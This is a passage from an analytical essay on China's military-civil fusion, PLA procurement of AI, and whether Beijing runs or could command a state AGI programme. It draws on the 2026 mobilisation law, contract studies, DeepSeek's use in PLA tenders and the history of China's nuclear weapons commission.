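The mobilisation law is the strongest of the five. Its revised version took effect on 1 October 2026. Article 10 gives organisations some preparatory duties in peacetime, and once the state decides to mobilise they "should complete the prescribed mobilisation tasks". The State Council and the CMC propose mobilisation, the legislature's standing committee decides on it, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the CMC may take the necessary measures before the standing committee decides, while reporting to it at the same time. Threats to China's "development interests" can also justify mobilisation, and that term could cover a great deal.

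Two articles bear directly on AI. Article 7 requires the state to build a data service for mobilisation, and Article 8 requires it to apply advanced technology and develop mobilisation forces in emerging fields. The April draft had a shorter version of Article 7, but its opening articles had nothing like Article 8. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) concludes that Article 7 removes "any meaningful legal firewall" between Chinese companies and the army. Datenna sells research on Chinese companies, so it benefits from such alarm, and the text of Article 7 is milder than its conclusion suggests. The article allows the state to collect data "closely related" to mobilisation in accordance with the law, and requires it to keep the data secure.

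Datenna also lists the sectors that must prepare for defence tasks in peacetime under Article 60, including telecommunications, network security, news media and energy. The list does not name AI, but a large cloud company might well count under telecommunications or network security.

Chinese accounts present the revision as a routine, overdue update. Xu Kui of the National Defence University told a Central Military Commission news site that it puts into law the party's 2019 decision to reform the mobilisation system, and adapts the system to wars fought with information technology and AI. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026) ridicules foreign claims that the law lowers the threshold for war. These accounts have a point about continuity, since the 2010 version already let a mobilisation committee issue directives to businesses during a mobilisation (Library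 of Congress, 2010). Other countries have such powers too, including the United States under its Defense Production Act of 1950.

The difference is what a company could do about an order it thought unlawful. Most of these duties apply only "in accordance with the law", which ought to limit them. But a Chinese company would have to challenge the order in courts that answer to the party, and its managers would know what had happened to other firms that displeased the leadership. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. Fear of similar treatment may lead a company to help the army even when no law requires it.

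### Party branches, small shareholdings and passports

The party also has people inside companies. Its charter requires a party branch wherever at least three full members work, and according to official figures, about 73 percent of private companies had a party organisation at the end of 2017. A branch secretary can tell managers what the party wants, and managers who are party members can face party discipline if they ignore it.

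But a company's party branch reports to civilian party committees, usually local ones, while the PLA's party committees report up to the CMC. The two hierarchies meet only near the top, so a general who wanted something from a company's branch would have to send his request up through the army's hierarchy and hope that it came down through the civilian one. The branches therefore strengthen Xi's hold over companies much more than they strengthen the army's.

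State shareholdings work in a similar way. In April 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The regulator is mainly concerned with what appears online, so the seat is good evidence of civilian control over content but does little to show that the military controls ByteDance's AI.

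Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It then sold the Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. They still classify Tengden as a nontraditional vendor because it does not report state ownership. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, where he helped design fighters. A firm like this may work for the army without pressure from its shareholders.

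The state can also stop people and companies from leaving. Staff who work on classified projects are under formal travel controls, which continue after they leave their posts. According to Yang, in Bitzinger and colleagues' collection, the controls last at least one year after an ordinary classified position, two after an important one and three after a core one. For people who worked on ballistic missiles or nuclear weapons, they last at least five years.

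Recent cases suggest that officials now restrict some AI staff who hold no such post. In March 2025 the technology news site *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models had drawn wide attention that January, had handed in their passports. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale.

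These cases show that Beijing regards AI talent as a national asset and will override a private sale to keep it. None of them shows the army receiving anything from DeepSeek or Manus, and a government can keep a technology from foreigners while leaving its owners to run it.

### Why so few companies joined

Sceptics point first to the three certificates a private company needs to develop weapons or equipment. Yang describes the secrecy certificate as the hardest and most expensive to get. To qualify, a company must have existed for three years, have no direct foreign shareholders, and have no more than 20 percent indirect foreign ownership. Its directors, senior managers and project staff must be Chinese citizens with no foreign residence permit and no foreign spouse. People from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as foreign for this purpose. The company must also set up a secrecy committee,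 keep records of a year's secrecy work, pass an inspection of its premises, and accept further inspections for as long as it holds the certificate.

Many AI companies would struggle to meet these conditions. They have raised money from foreign investors or sold shares abroad, and they compete for researchers who have studied or worked in other countries. The state's secrecy rules thus keep some of China's best AI companies away from the army's most sensitive projects, even though fusion is meant to bring such companies into military work. A company could try to set up a separate, wholly Chinese firm for that work.

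Established arms makers did not want to share the business either. Evron, in the same collection, cites a Chinese legal newspaper's finding that interested parties had deliberately blocked the laws that fusion required. As of 2019 the PLA still bought weapons at cost plus 5 percent, which gave the big state groups no reason to cut costs or look for better suppliers. Yang adds that army buyers and state arms companies sometimes demanded a secrecy certificate from private bidders even for unclassified goods. Private companies also feared for their intellectual property, and some withheld technology from state firms because they did not trust the law to protect it.

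Lafferty found the same reluctance among officials. Many waited for their superiors to act, or counted any meeting between soldiers and civilians as successful fusion. Lafferty argues that local officials and company managers were being asked to give up time and money for a goal that mostly benefited somebody else. This is more convincing than the explanation of Chinese analysts, who blamed poor understanding of the policy.

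The numbers from that period support the sceptics. Evron reports that civilian companies needed up to half a year, and probably much longer, to get a supplier's licence, and that about 2,000 had one in early 2019. Yang puts the number of companies that could contribute to defence at around 500,000, so roughly 0.4 percent of them had a licence.

Pompeo's claim that companies must share their technology under penalty of law is hard to reconcile with the participation figures, because it would mean that hundreds of thousands of companies were breaking the law with no apparent consequences. His defenders could argue that the state secretly compels only the few companies whose technology it needs, but that is a much weaker claim, and participation figures can't test it. The figures are also at least seven years old, so they predate the present AI boom and come from a time when the party was still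 building the policy's institutions.

### What 2,857 contracts reveal

The best recent evidence comes from McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including language models, drones, simulators and logistics software. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand.

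3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two, counting subsidiaries with their parents. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the universities and research institutes.

This is a real change from 2019, but state-owned companies still win most of the money. Among contracts with a published price, they won $242.9 million, private companies $100.8 million (about 26 percent) and research institutions $43.4 million. The average state contract was worth $747,340, more than four times the private average of $170,048. In QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), the policy analyst Charles Sun writes that private firms, and not the state's defence industry, are "doing most of the delivering".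 That is fair by number of contracts but, on these figures, wrong by value.

The old arms industry also dominates among the companies that won the most contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military radars and command systems, won 90. Only one private company, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20. It sold the PLA speech-processing and decision-support systems.

Most of the 243 private winners are small; 208 had registered capital of less than $10 million. Those the study describes make products such as drones, satellite-image software and simulators. One of them, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company that also trains language models. The others have little in common with the companies that might build AGI, so their eagerness to sell to the army is weak evidence about what a leading AI laboratory would do.

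The large number of losing bids is informative too. More than 2,200 organisations tried to win these contracts and failed. Companies do not usually compete for work that the state forces on them, so for this part of the market the ordinary explanation is enough. The PLA pays, and a public contract can lead to more profitable private ones. Registered suppliers also get subsidies and some prestige. (The notices list only the three best bids, so the number of losers was probably higher.)

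But award notices cover only the PLA's open purchases. They exclude classified contracts and any work a company did without a contract. If the army took a model under the intelligence law, no notice would appear. The study was therefore bound to find companies selling to the army, and its results would look much the same whether or not others were secretly giving in to pressure.

The spending figures need similar caution. About a quarter of the notices give no price, and the 2,090 that do add up to $535.5 million over two years. If China spends $300 billion a year on its armed forces, that is less than a tenth of one percent of its military spending over the same period. The PLA may spend very little on AI, but more plausibly most of its AI spending is missing from these figures. The researchers do not treat their sample as representative.

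Ownership is also uncertain, because "private" in the study means only that a company doesn't report being state-owned. iFlytek Digital was an iFlytek subsidiary until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives owned the buyers. McFaul and colleagues say that many of the companies they classify as private almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. A notice also records only who won the contract, not whether the product was delivered or worked.

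### DeepSeek in the army's tenders

DeepSeek is a better test than the drone makers because it is a leading AI company with no background in defence. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools built on DeepSeek's models, from about six months of 2025. Private companies won most of the resulting contracts.

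None of this required DeepSeek's help, because the company publishes the weights of its main models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anybody can download and adapt them. The suppliers that the foundation identifies are integrators, which install a free model on Chinese hardware and fit it to the army's needs. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had also adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, but this was not taken as evidence that Meta was at the army's service.

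An unnamed American official alleged a closer relationship in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The claim may be true, but the official published no documents to support it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi at a symposium in February 2025, but this shows little more than the party leader's interest in the company.

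PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Institutes that design aircraft and train officers have argued for using them widely, partly because they run on Chinese chips. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy warn that the large reasoning model is too big for small drones and that the smaller one sometimes recommends over-aggressive targeting. Others worry that publicly available code makes the systems easier to attack. The researchers write like users of somebody else's product, not like members of an army that can order DeepSeek to fix the faults, although a classified project could exist without their knowledge.

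Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the integrators, is a private company of 266 people in China's coal belt. It has clearance for classified work, builds on Huawei chips and won one of the biggest DeepSeek-related contracts. On 8 February 2026 a PLA procurement department banned it from all military contracts for a year because it had submitted false documents in a bid.

Sun attributes both the company's success and its fraud to demand for military AI growing faster than the PLA's ability to check suppliers, which rewards small firms that promise a lot quickly. His explanation fits the agency model well, since the army is again buying something it can't easily inspect. The PLA also punished 100 Trust as one would expect a customer to. It stopped buying from the company and publicised the reason, but did not replace the managers.

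Sun identifies another pressure, which may matter more for the leading laboratories. American export controls have made Nvidia's chips hard to obtain, so Chinese companies rely more on Huawei's chips and the state's goodwill for computing power. He argues that companies can visibly prove their loyalty by winning PLA contracts. This is plausible for a firm like 100 Trust, whose customers are mostly state bodies, but Sun offers no case in which officials made computing power conditional on military work. If they did, a laboratory that needed tens of thousands of chips for its next model would find it hard to refuse.

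### Selling, compulsion and command

An army can buy a company's help, compel that help, or command the company itself. Writers on military-civil fusion often conflate the three, but the difference matters a good deal for AGI.

A hypothetical laboratory in Shanghai has an unreleased model better than anything on the market. An army institute wants a version that can plan supply movements. If it tries to buy one, it publishes a tender or approaches the laboratory privately, and the managers can say no. If they say yes, they deliver what the contract specifies and keep the original model. They can still sell to other customers and train whatever they like next.

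Under compulsion, the managers of a laboratory can't refuse a task from the state. An official can impose one by invoking the National Security Law, or the State Council and the CMC can do so by mobilising the economy. The laboratory may have to give the army a copy of its model or time on its computers. But the managers still run the laboratory. They decide how to carry out the task and who works on it, and they return to their own plans once it is done. They also know more about the model than the official does, so they can delay or hand over a weaker version, much as the colonel with the faulty guidance system could lie about his test.

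If the army commanded the laboratory, officers would decide which models it trains next, who may use them and which researchers stay. A manager who objected would lose his job. The army would control an AGI before it was built, whereas a buyer or a requisitioning official gets access only to what the laboratory has already chosen to build.

There is strong evidence that AI firms sell to the army, although most of it concerns small firms. The state also has the legal power to compel firms to help, especially after mobilisation, but this power is vaguer in peacetime. McFaul and colleagues, the Jamestown Foundation and Sun document no AI company that gave the army its technology because a law forced it to. The secrecy duty in the intelligence law would hide some such cases, so their absence from the public record is weaker evidence than it would be in a more open country. There is no good public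 evidence that the PLA commands any leading AI company.

That assessment would change if a leaked or published order showed that the CMC or one of its departments had told a laboratory, without a contract, what to train or whom to give access. It would also change if an officer inside the company had power over appointments comparable to a commissar's in a brigade. A military representative who only checks what the army buys would prove much less, because the PLA has long kept such representatives in arms factories. It would also be telling if the army held the only complete copy of a model's weights, or if researchers who refused an assignment faced military discipline.

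Early signs are most likely to appear in the militia, which is part of China's armed forces and takes its orders from military commands. In *Devin Thorne Testimony*, Thorne (2024) told a commission of the US Congress about "new-type" militias, which draw on civilians with technical skills, and considered their wartime role alongside that of private companies. An engineer in such a unit answers to both a company manager and a military officer. If a leading laboratory's staff formed a unit whose peacetime duties included work on the laboratory's own models, the army would command some of the people who build them, even without authority over the company.

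## Whether China has a state AGI effort

The army does not appear to command any leading AI company, but the civilian government could still be steering such companies towards AGI. A state AGI effort would be a programme to build AGI that the state directs and largely pays for, whoever employs the researchers. China has such an effort on a small scale, because its governments fund several institutes that openly aim at AGI. But its best models come from competing companies, and there is little sign that the state decides what those companies build.

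Specialists disagree mainly about what Beijing wants. Some read its policy papers since 2017 as a steady move toward AGI, while others see a plan to use AI throughout the economy.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI+"

The best-known argument that China has a state AGI effort is Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which the Jamestown Foundation published in October 2025. Johnson begins with the national AI plan of July 2017, which listed the mathematics and theory of "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. In October 2018 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI and urged scientists to explore unexplored areas of the field. Xi held another in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and called for advances in basic theory and for chips and software under Chinese control.

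In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" directive on spreading AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. Johnson thinks this completed AGI's move from a distant hope to a policy goal. In his account, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the breakthroughs into products.

AGI hardly appears in these documents. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds one passing mention in the 2017 plan and no direct reference in "AI+". Xi did not use the term in 2018, as Johnson concedes, or in April 2025, as Chan points out. Johnson argues that the party's phrase "new-generation AI" has included general intelligence since 2017, so Xi had no need to mention it again. That may be right, but then almost any official praise for AI research would count as support for AGI, and it is hard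 to say what evidence could prove Johnson wrong.

Local governments have been more explicit. In 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures on "general artificial intelligence" that included seeking new routes to it through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 teams. Johnson treats these as trials for a national goal. However, David Lin's War on the Rocks article *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) notes that Anhui's AI plan justifies its investments by competition with other regions, not by any strategic directive from the centre. A province competing with its neighbours may well adopt a fashionable term without the central government having asked for AGI.

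### BIGAI and Wuhan

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is better evidence of a state AGI effort than the policy papers, because the state pays people there to work on AGI. It opened in 2020 with the backing of the Beijing city government and two national ministries, and works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, was previously a leading computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. He thinks a machine will become generally intelligent by acting in an environment and pursuing values of its own, not by training on stored text as language models do.

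Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute in Wuhan. According to *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), the most ambitious use of his ideas is in that city. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to supply the city's industry with AI. In 2022 Zhu's side, led by Peking University, set up its own institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator". Officials could use this virtual society of millions of simulated people to test policies and follow crowd movements. The simulator's builders expect the AI to become more capable by taking part in real and simulated social life, with the party's values built in from the start.

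Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the Wuhan project to the rest of the country if it succeeds, because Chinese policies often begin as local demonstrations. Nobody has yet shown that the project has succeeded. The new five-year plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, encourages the kinds of AI that Zhu favours, but its section on models does not mention Wuhan or the simulator.

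The computing power involved is also small. Wuhan's AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's main model, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, about the speed at which an Nvidia H100 chip runs at the precision normally used for training, so the centre was roughly equal to 400 H100s. American companies deploy AI chips by the hundred thousand, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Zhu would reply that his approach needs little data and less computing. If he is right, the centre's size matters less, but the leading systems so far have come from the approach he rejects.

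BIGAI and the Wuhan institutes therefore count as state AGI efforts, but they are research programmes and do not control the models most likely to become AGI.

### One phrase, two meanings

Much of the dispute depends on the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "for general use", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", so the term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that translates, writes code and describes pictures. A footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations, chosen according to context. Translations differ even within Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where one translator notes that both meanings are possible and chooses "general purpose AI", while Hannas and his co-authors write "AGI".

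One sentence in the five-year plan encourages innovation in several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the English translation available from WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce. This sentence can be used to compare the two readings.

If the term means AGI, the Chinese state has told its officials to look for a way to build machines as capable as people. Paul Triolo reads it this way in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments on the plan. The wording gives him some support, since the plan calls for exploring a path and general-purpose models already exist. The plan's next sentence also deals with general-purpose language models, so if the term meant only general-purpose models, the two sentences would nearly repeat each other.

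If the term means general-purpose AI, the sentence is an instruction to officials to try different ways of developing versatile systems. Johanna Costigan reads it this way in the same collection. The context fits her reading well, because the technologies listed just before the sentence are ordinary research topics such as AI agents and robots. The Chinese text, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, also has no word for "towards". A more literal translation is "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which could describe something that already exists.

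A commenter on that post argues that five-year plans matter more than the 2017 plan did, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on them. But this sentence sets no target that could be used to judge those leaders for promotion. Costigan adds that the government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI.

Chan prefers the milder reading and quotes a 2023 People's Daily article that contrasts general AI with AI built for one task. The quotation supports him less than he thinks, because the same passage calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as able to generalise as a person does, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. However, the passage doesn't mention machines that improve themselves or give one country a decisive lead, which are the ideas that make AGI urgent in Washington.

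Some Chinese writers clearly mean AGI. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which PLA Daily printed in January 2025, Rong and Hu (2025) spell out the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI". Both teach at the PLA's National Defence University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. They warn that people may be unable to control AGI and that an enemy could use it for a surprise attack, so at least some people in the army take AGI seriously in the strong sense. But the article's English translator found no visible follow-up, and later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models. The translator also thinks that most of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better than AGI. That seems right for the policy papers, but it does not apply to BIGAI, whose founder has explained what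 he is trying to build.

### Companies that want AGI and a state that wants customers for it

The heads of China's AI companies talk about AGI more openly than its officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a path through AGI to systems that improve themselves and surpass people. The founders of Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have similar aims. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* criticises Western observers who treat DeepSeek as the only Chinese company pursuing AGI.

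Officials mostly want companies and public bodies to use AI. The "AI+" directive aims for 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no comparable target for the capability of the best models. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings) describes Chinese developers as racing on measures other than raw capability, partly because of this policy and partly because they lack chips. They compete to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and build them into machines.

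Johnson argues that the adoption targets are compatible with pursuing AGI, because widespread use brings in money and public support that help pay for frontier research. This is a good reason not to treat the targets as proof of indifference to AGI, but it doesn't show that the state directs the research.

The behaviour of Chinese AI companies suggests that China does not have a state AGI effort. David Lin describes a market of about 5,100 AI firms in which ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99 percent in May 2024, and DeepSeek made a 75 percent cut permanent two years later. More than thirty provincial-level governments back their own favourites. A state running a single programme would be unlikely to let its participants ruin one another's profits. In *China's Approach to AI*, an essay for the Made in China Journal, Yu (2026) sums up the arrangement with an official slogan: the government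 builds the stage and companies put on the show. The government's role includes planning power stations and data centres together and guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand.

Ben Murphy, another DigiChina contributor, points out that the five-year plan promises leading companies more say over technical methods, partners and spending, even in state-funded projects. Charles Sun, also a contributor, thinks the state uses prices to get what it wants from companies. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20 percent cheaper when public bodies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese chips. These incentives influence which chips a company buys, but don't require it to build AGI.

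The plan is more forceful about chips. It promises "unconventional measures" for a list of technologies that includes integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software, but not AI models. The closest thing in the plan to an order to build AGI is a call for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which appears under brain science, beside work on treatments for brain disease.

The Wire China argued in 2026 that analysts had concluded too quickly that China didn't care about AGI, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had come close to the frontier. Those models show that Chinese companies are serious about AGI, but they are little evidence about the state, because private companies built both.

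### Where Chinese AI stands

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone could download, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap from benchmark scores. The best American open model was about six months behind.

The real gap is probably larger. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that it may be widening, because American companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. Chinese companies may also hold some back, but they have less computing power to build them.

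China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger is one of the largest in China. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips use more energy for the same work.

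The gap in spending is similarly large. Brookings puts Alibaba's planned investment in AI at $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's model team, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

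Chinese companies can stay close to the leaders with so few resources partly because it costs less to follow than to lead. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown it works. Observers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July also found the industry adapting to its chip shortage, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But copying and adapting may not be enough if the next advance needs a training run that no single Chinese company can afford.

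### Why scarce chips could bring the state in

Companies might need the state's help with several things, but most of that help does not require a merger. The government can fund five laboratories as easily as one and build power stations for all of them, and the laboratories already share many of their methods by publishing models. Chips are different, because export controls limit imports and Chinese factories can't quickly make up the shortfall. For now, one laboratory can get many more chips only if others get fewer.

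Suppose, using invented numbers, that training the first AGI takes 80,000 chips for four months, or 320,000 chip-months, and that five Chinese companies have 20,000 chips each. Any one of them would need 16 months, by which time an American rival would already be past that point. With all 100,000 chips in one place, they could finish in a little over three months. The companies wouldn't pool their chips voluntarily, because four of them would have to give up their own models to help a competitor. Only the state could make them do it. An American company that wants 100,000 chips can buy them, so Washington has less reason to step in.

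The example makes pooling look better than it would be. Chips that train one model must exchange data constantly, so they have to sit close together on very fast connections, and Huawei's chips can't run software written for Nvidia's without extra work. Five companies' data centres in five provinces are therefore not equivalent to one large data centre. The state would probably have to move the chips or send new ones to a single site. It would also be relying on one team's method, and the companies' customers would lose service while the chips were being used for training.

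Beijing would accept those drawbacks only if it thought that reaching AGI a year late would be a disaster. Chan sees little sign of that belief in China, where officials treat AI more like electricity or the internet, which a country can adopt after a rival and still use better. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, thinks Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, so the comparison may understate how much officials expect from it. A shortage of chips makes pooling useful, but Beijing would probably have to fear losing a race before it acted, and a sudden American lead could cause that fear.

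### Signs that an effort had begun

The most important sign of a state AGI effort would be pooled chips. In July 2026 officials at the Shanghai conference presented a plan to join China's computing centres in one national grid. The plan will take decades, and its purpose is to make computing a public utility as easy to use as a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). A grid of this kind finds idle machines for many small users, whereas an AGI programme would use many machines for one job. Local governments are also still building their own computing capacity. The city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops in the second half of 2026, Deng (2026) reported in *China, long seen as the world’s factory, is now building AI*. The five-year plan's call for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters is more relevant,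 because if the state built one and reserved it for a single laboratory, that would be strong evidence of an AGI programme.

Chan also suggests watching chip imports. He argued in February 2026 that a government in a hurry to build AGI would have bought as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, but that Beijing held back to protect its own chipmakers. In September Yu was still describing official pressure on state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. This restraint is weaker evidence against a state AGI effort than it seems, because a secret military programme might also avoid American chips.

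If the state reassigned AI researchers, that would be stronger evidence of a state effort. Well-known people from several companies might stop publishing at about the same time. David Lin's June 2026 account instead describes ByteDance and Tencent luring researchers from rivals with offers worth millions. The travel restrictions on some AI staff keep them in China but leave them free to change employers.

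As for secrecy, AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports that Xi used the Shanghai conference to promote open-source AI, and in December anyone could still download Moonshot's best model. A single company that stopped publishing its models might just want to charge for them, and Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina collection that the five-year plan leaves companies free to do so. If all the leading companies stopped within a few weeks, a state order would be the likelier explanation.

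A programme that was secret from the start might show none of this. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a state effort in 2025, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. Such a programme could hide its documents and most of its staff, but it would have more trouble hiding tens of thousands of chips, because every large AI company in China is short of them.

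The last sign would be a commission or office dedicated to AGI. The party has a commission for science and technology as a whole, but the five-year plan's sentence on general AI does not assign the work to any commission, ministry or laboratory. This omission is good evidence that no organised public programme exists yet. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing intends, because military-civil fusion was a national strategy for almost two years before the party gave it a commission.

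## Who would command a Chinese state AGI effort

No published Chinese document puts a person or an office in charge of building AGI. But the party has run a crash programme in a decisive technology before, and several of its present bodies have the authority to run another. The earlier programme, which Chinese writers call "two bombs, one satellite", gave China its first nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellite. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science, visited the programme's memorial in May 2026. China's State Council (2026) reports that he urged scientists to carry on the programme's spirit and encouraged leading technology companies to make original breakthroughs.

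### The commission that built the bomb

The party's leaders decided in January 1955 to develop atomic energy, which in practice meant a bomb. They relied on Soviet help until Moscow refused to share the technology in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. The Second Ministry of Machine Building was responsible for the work, but it needed other ministries' help with nearly everything. In July 1961 the CCP Central Committee (1961) ordered the health ministry to give the Second Ministry about 20 medical researchers and 30 senior doctors, told the trade unions to hand over a large sanatorium, and classed all the Second Ministry's goods as military freight.

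Each of these orders dealt with a single shortage. In 1962 the ministry proposed to test a bomb within two years, and Luo Ruiqing, a general and vice-premier, recommended a commission that could command everyone involved. Mao approved Luo's report on 3 November. According to *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system in development* (Jiang, 2025), the party's formal decision of 14 December gave the new Central Special Commission administrative power, so it could issue orders to ministries as well as coordinate them. *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025) dates the commission's second meeting to 29 November, before the formal decision. At that meeting, the members agreed to put the bomb ahead of other advanced weapons.

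Premier Zhou Enlai, the head of the civilian government, chaired the commission, although several of its members were soldiers, including Luo and the marshals Nie Rongzhen and He Long. Besides Zhou, it had seven vice-premiers and seven men of ministerial rank. When the Second Ministry reported trouble at its uranium mines in January 1963, the commission responded in March with eight decisions. Jiang counts 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities that worked on the bomb.

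Mao and a few colleagues set the goals, and the Second Ministry ran the main laboratories. Its Ninth Institute designed the weapon, with physicists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere. The Institute of Atomic Energy answered to both the ministry and the academy, but the ministry led. Chen finds that work on nuclear power, medicine and farming stopped or shrank as soon as weapons took priority.

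The CMC brought an army group home from Korea to build the missile range at Jiuquan and sent another to build the nuclear test base at Lop Nur (Science and Technology Daily, 2015). The army had a larger part in missiles than in the bomb, because the missile laboratories belonged to the defence ministry. In 1960 the ministry put the air force's commander, Liu Yalou, and his deputy in charge of the laboratories. Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who had led them until then, became a vice-president so that he could concentrate on the science.

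The test bases were army units, so commissars served alongside the commanders. Party secretaries did the equivalent job in the Second Ministry's institutes. Neither Chen nor Jiang describes commissars as having any part in choosing designs or dates.

Taylor Fravel's book *Active Defense*, excerpted in ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, traces the chain of command through the first nuclear test. From April 1964 Zhang Aiping, a general and member of the commission, managed the preparations and reported to Zhou, who had a special telephone line to the test site. In September some members of the commission wanted to test in October and others the following spring. Zhou took both options to Mao and to Liu Shaoqi, the head of state. Mao chose October, reasoning that the bomb would scare people.

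Zhou let only eight people know the timing. When a new forecast threatened the test, Zhang sent an assistant to Beijing to propose waiting for better weather. Zhou agreed and passed the report to eight other leaders, who approved the change. The men at the site could therefore get a delay, but bad weather is an easy reason for politicians to accept, and nobody in Beijing had to rely on a physicist's judgment.

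### What the Cultural Revolution did to the programme

Luo Ruiqing fell from power in December 1965. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution the next year, and He Long, Bo Yibo and Lu Dingyi, three more of the commission's seven vice-premiers, soon fell too. He Long died in custody in 1969.

The scientists were no safer. Rival factions split the missile ministry, and Zhou put it under military control in 1967. In June 1968 members of one faction beat Yao Tongbin, a rocket materials specialist, to death. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had helped lead the satellite work since 1958, killed himself that October. After Yao's death, Zhou ordered a list of scientists whom the authorities had to protect, by force if necessary.

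The weapons work continued anyway. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, two years and eight months after its first atomic test, and launched a satellite in 1970. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes the programme's success partly to the Central Committee and the army protecting it from Mao's interventions. That gives the Central Committee too much credit, since it barely functioned in the late 1960s. Zhou did most of the protecting, with the army's help, and only as far as Mao allowed.

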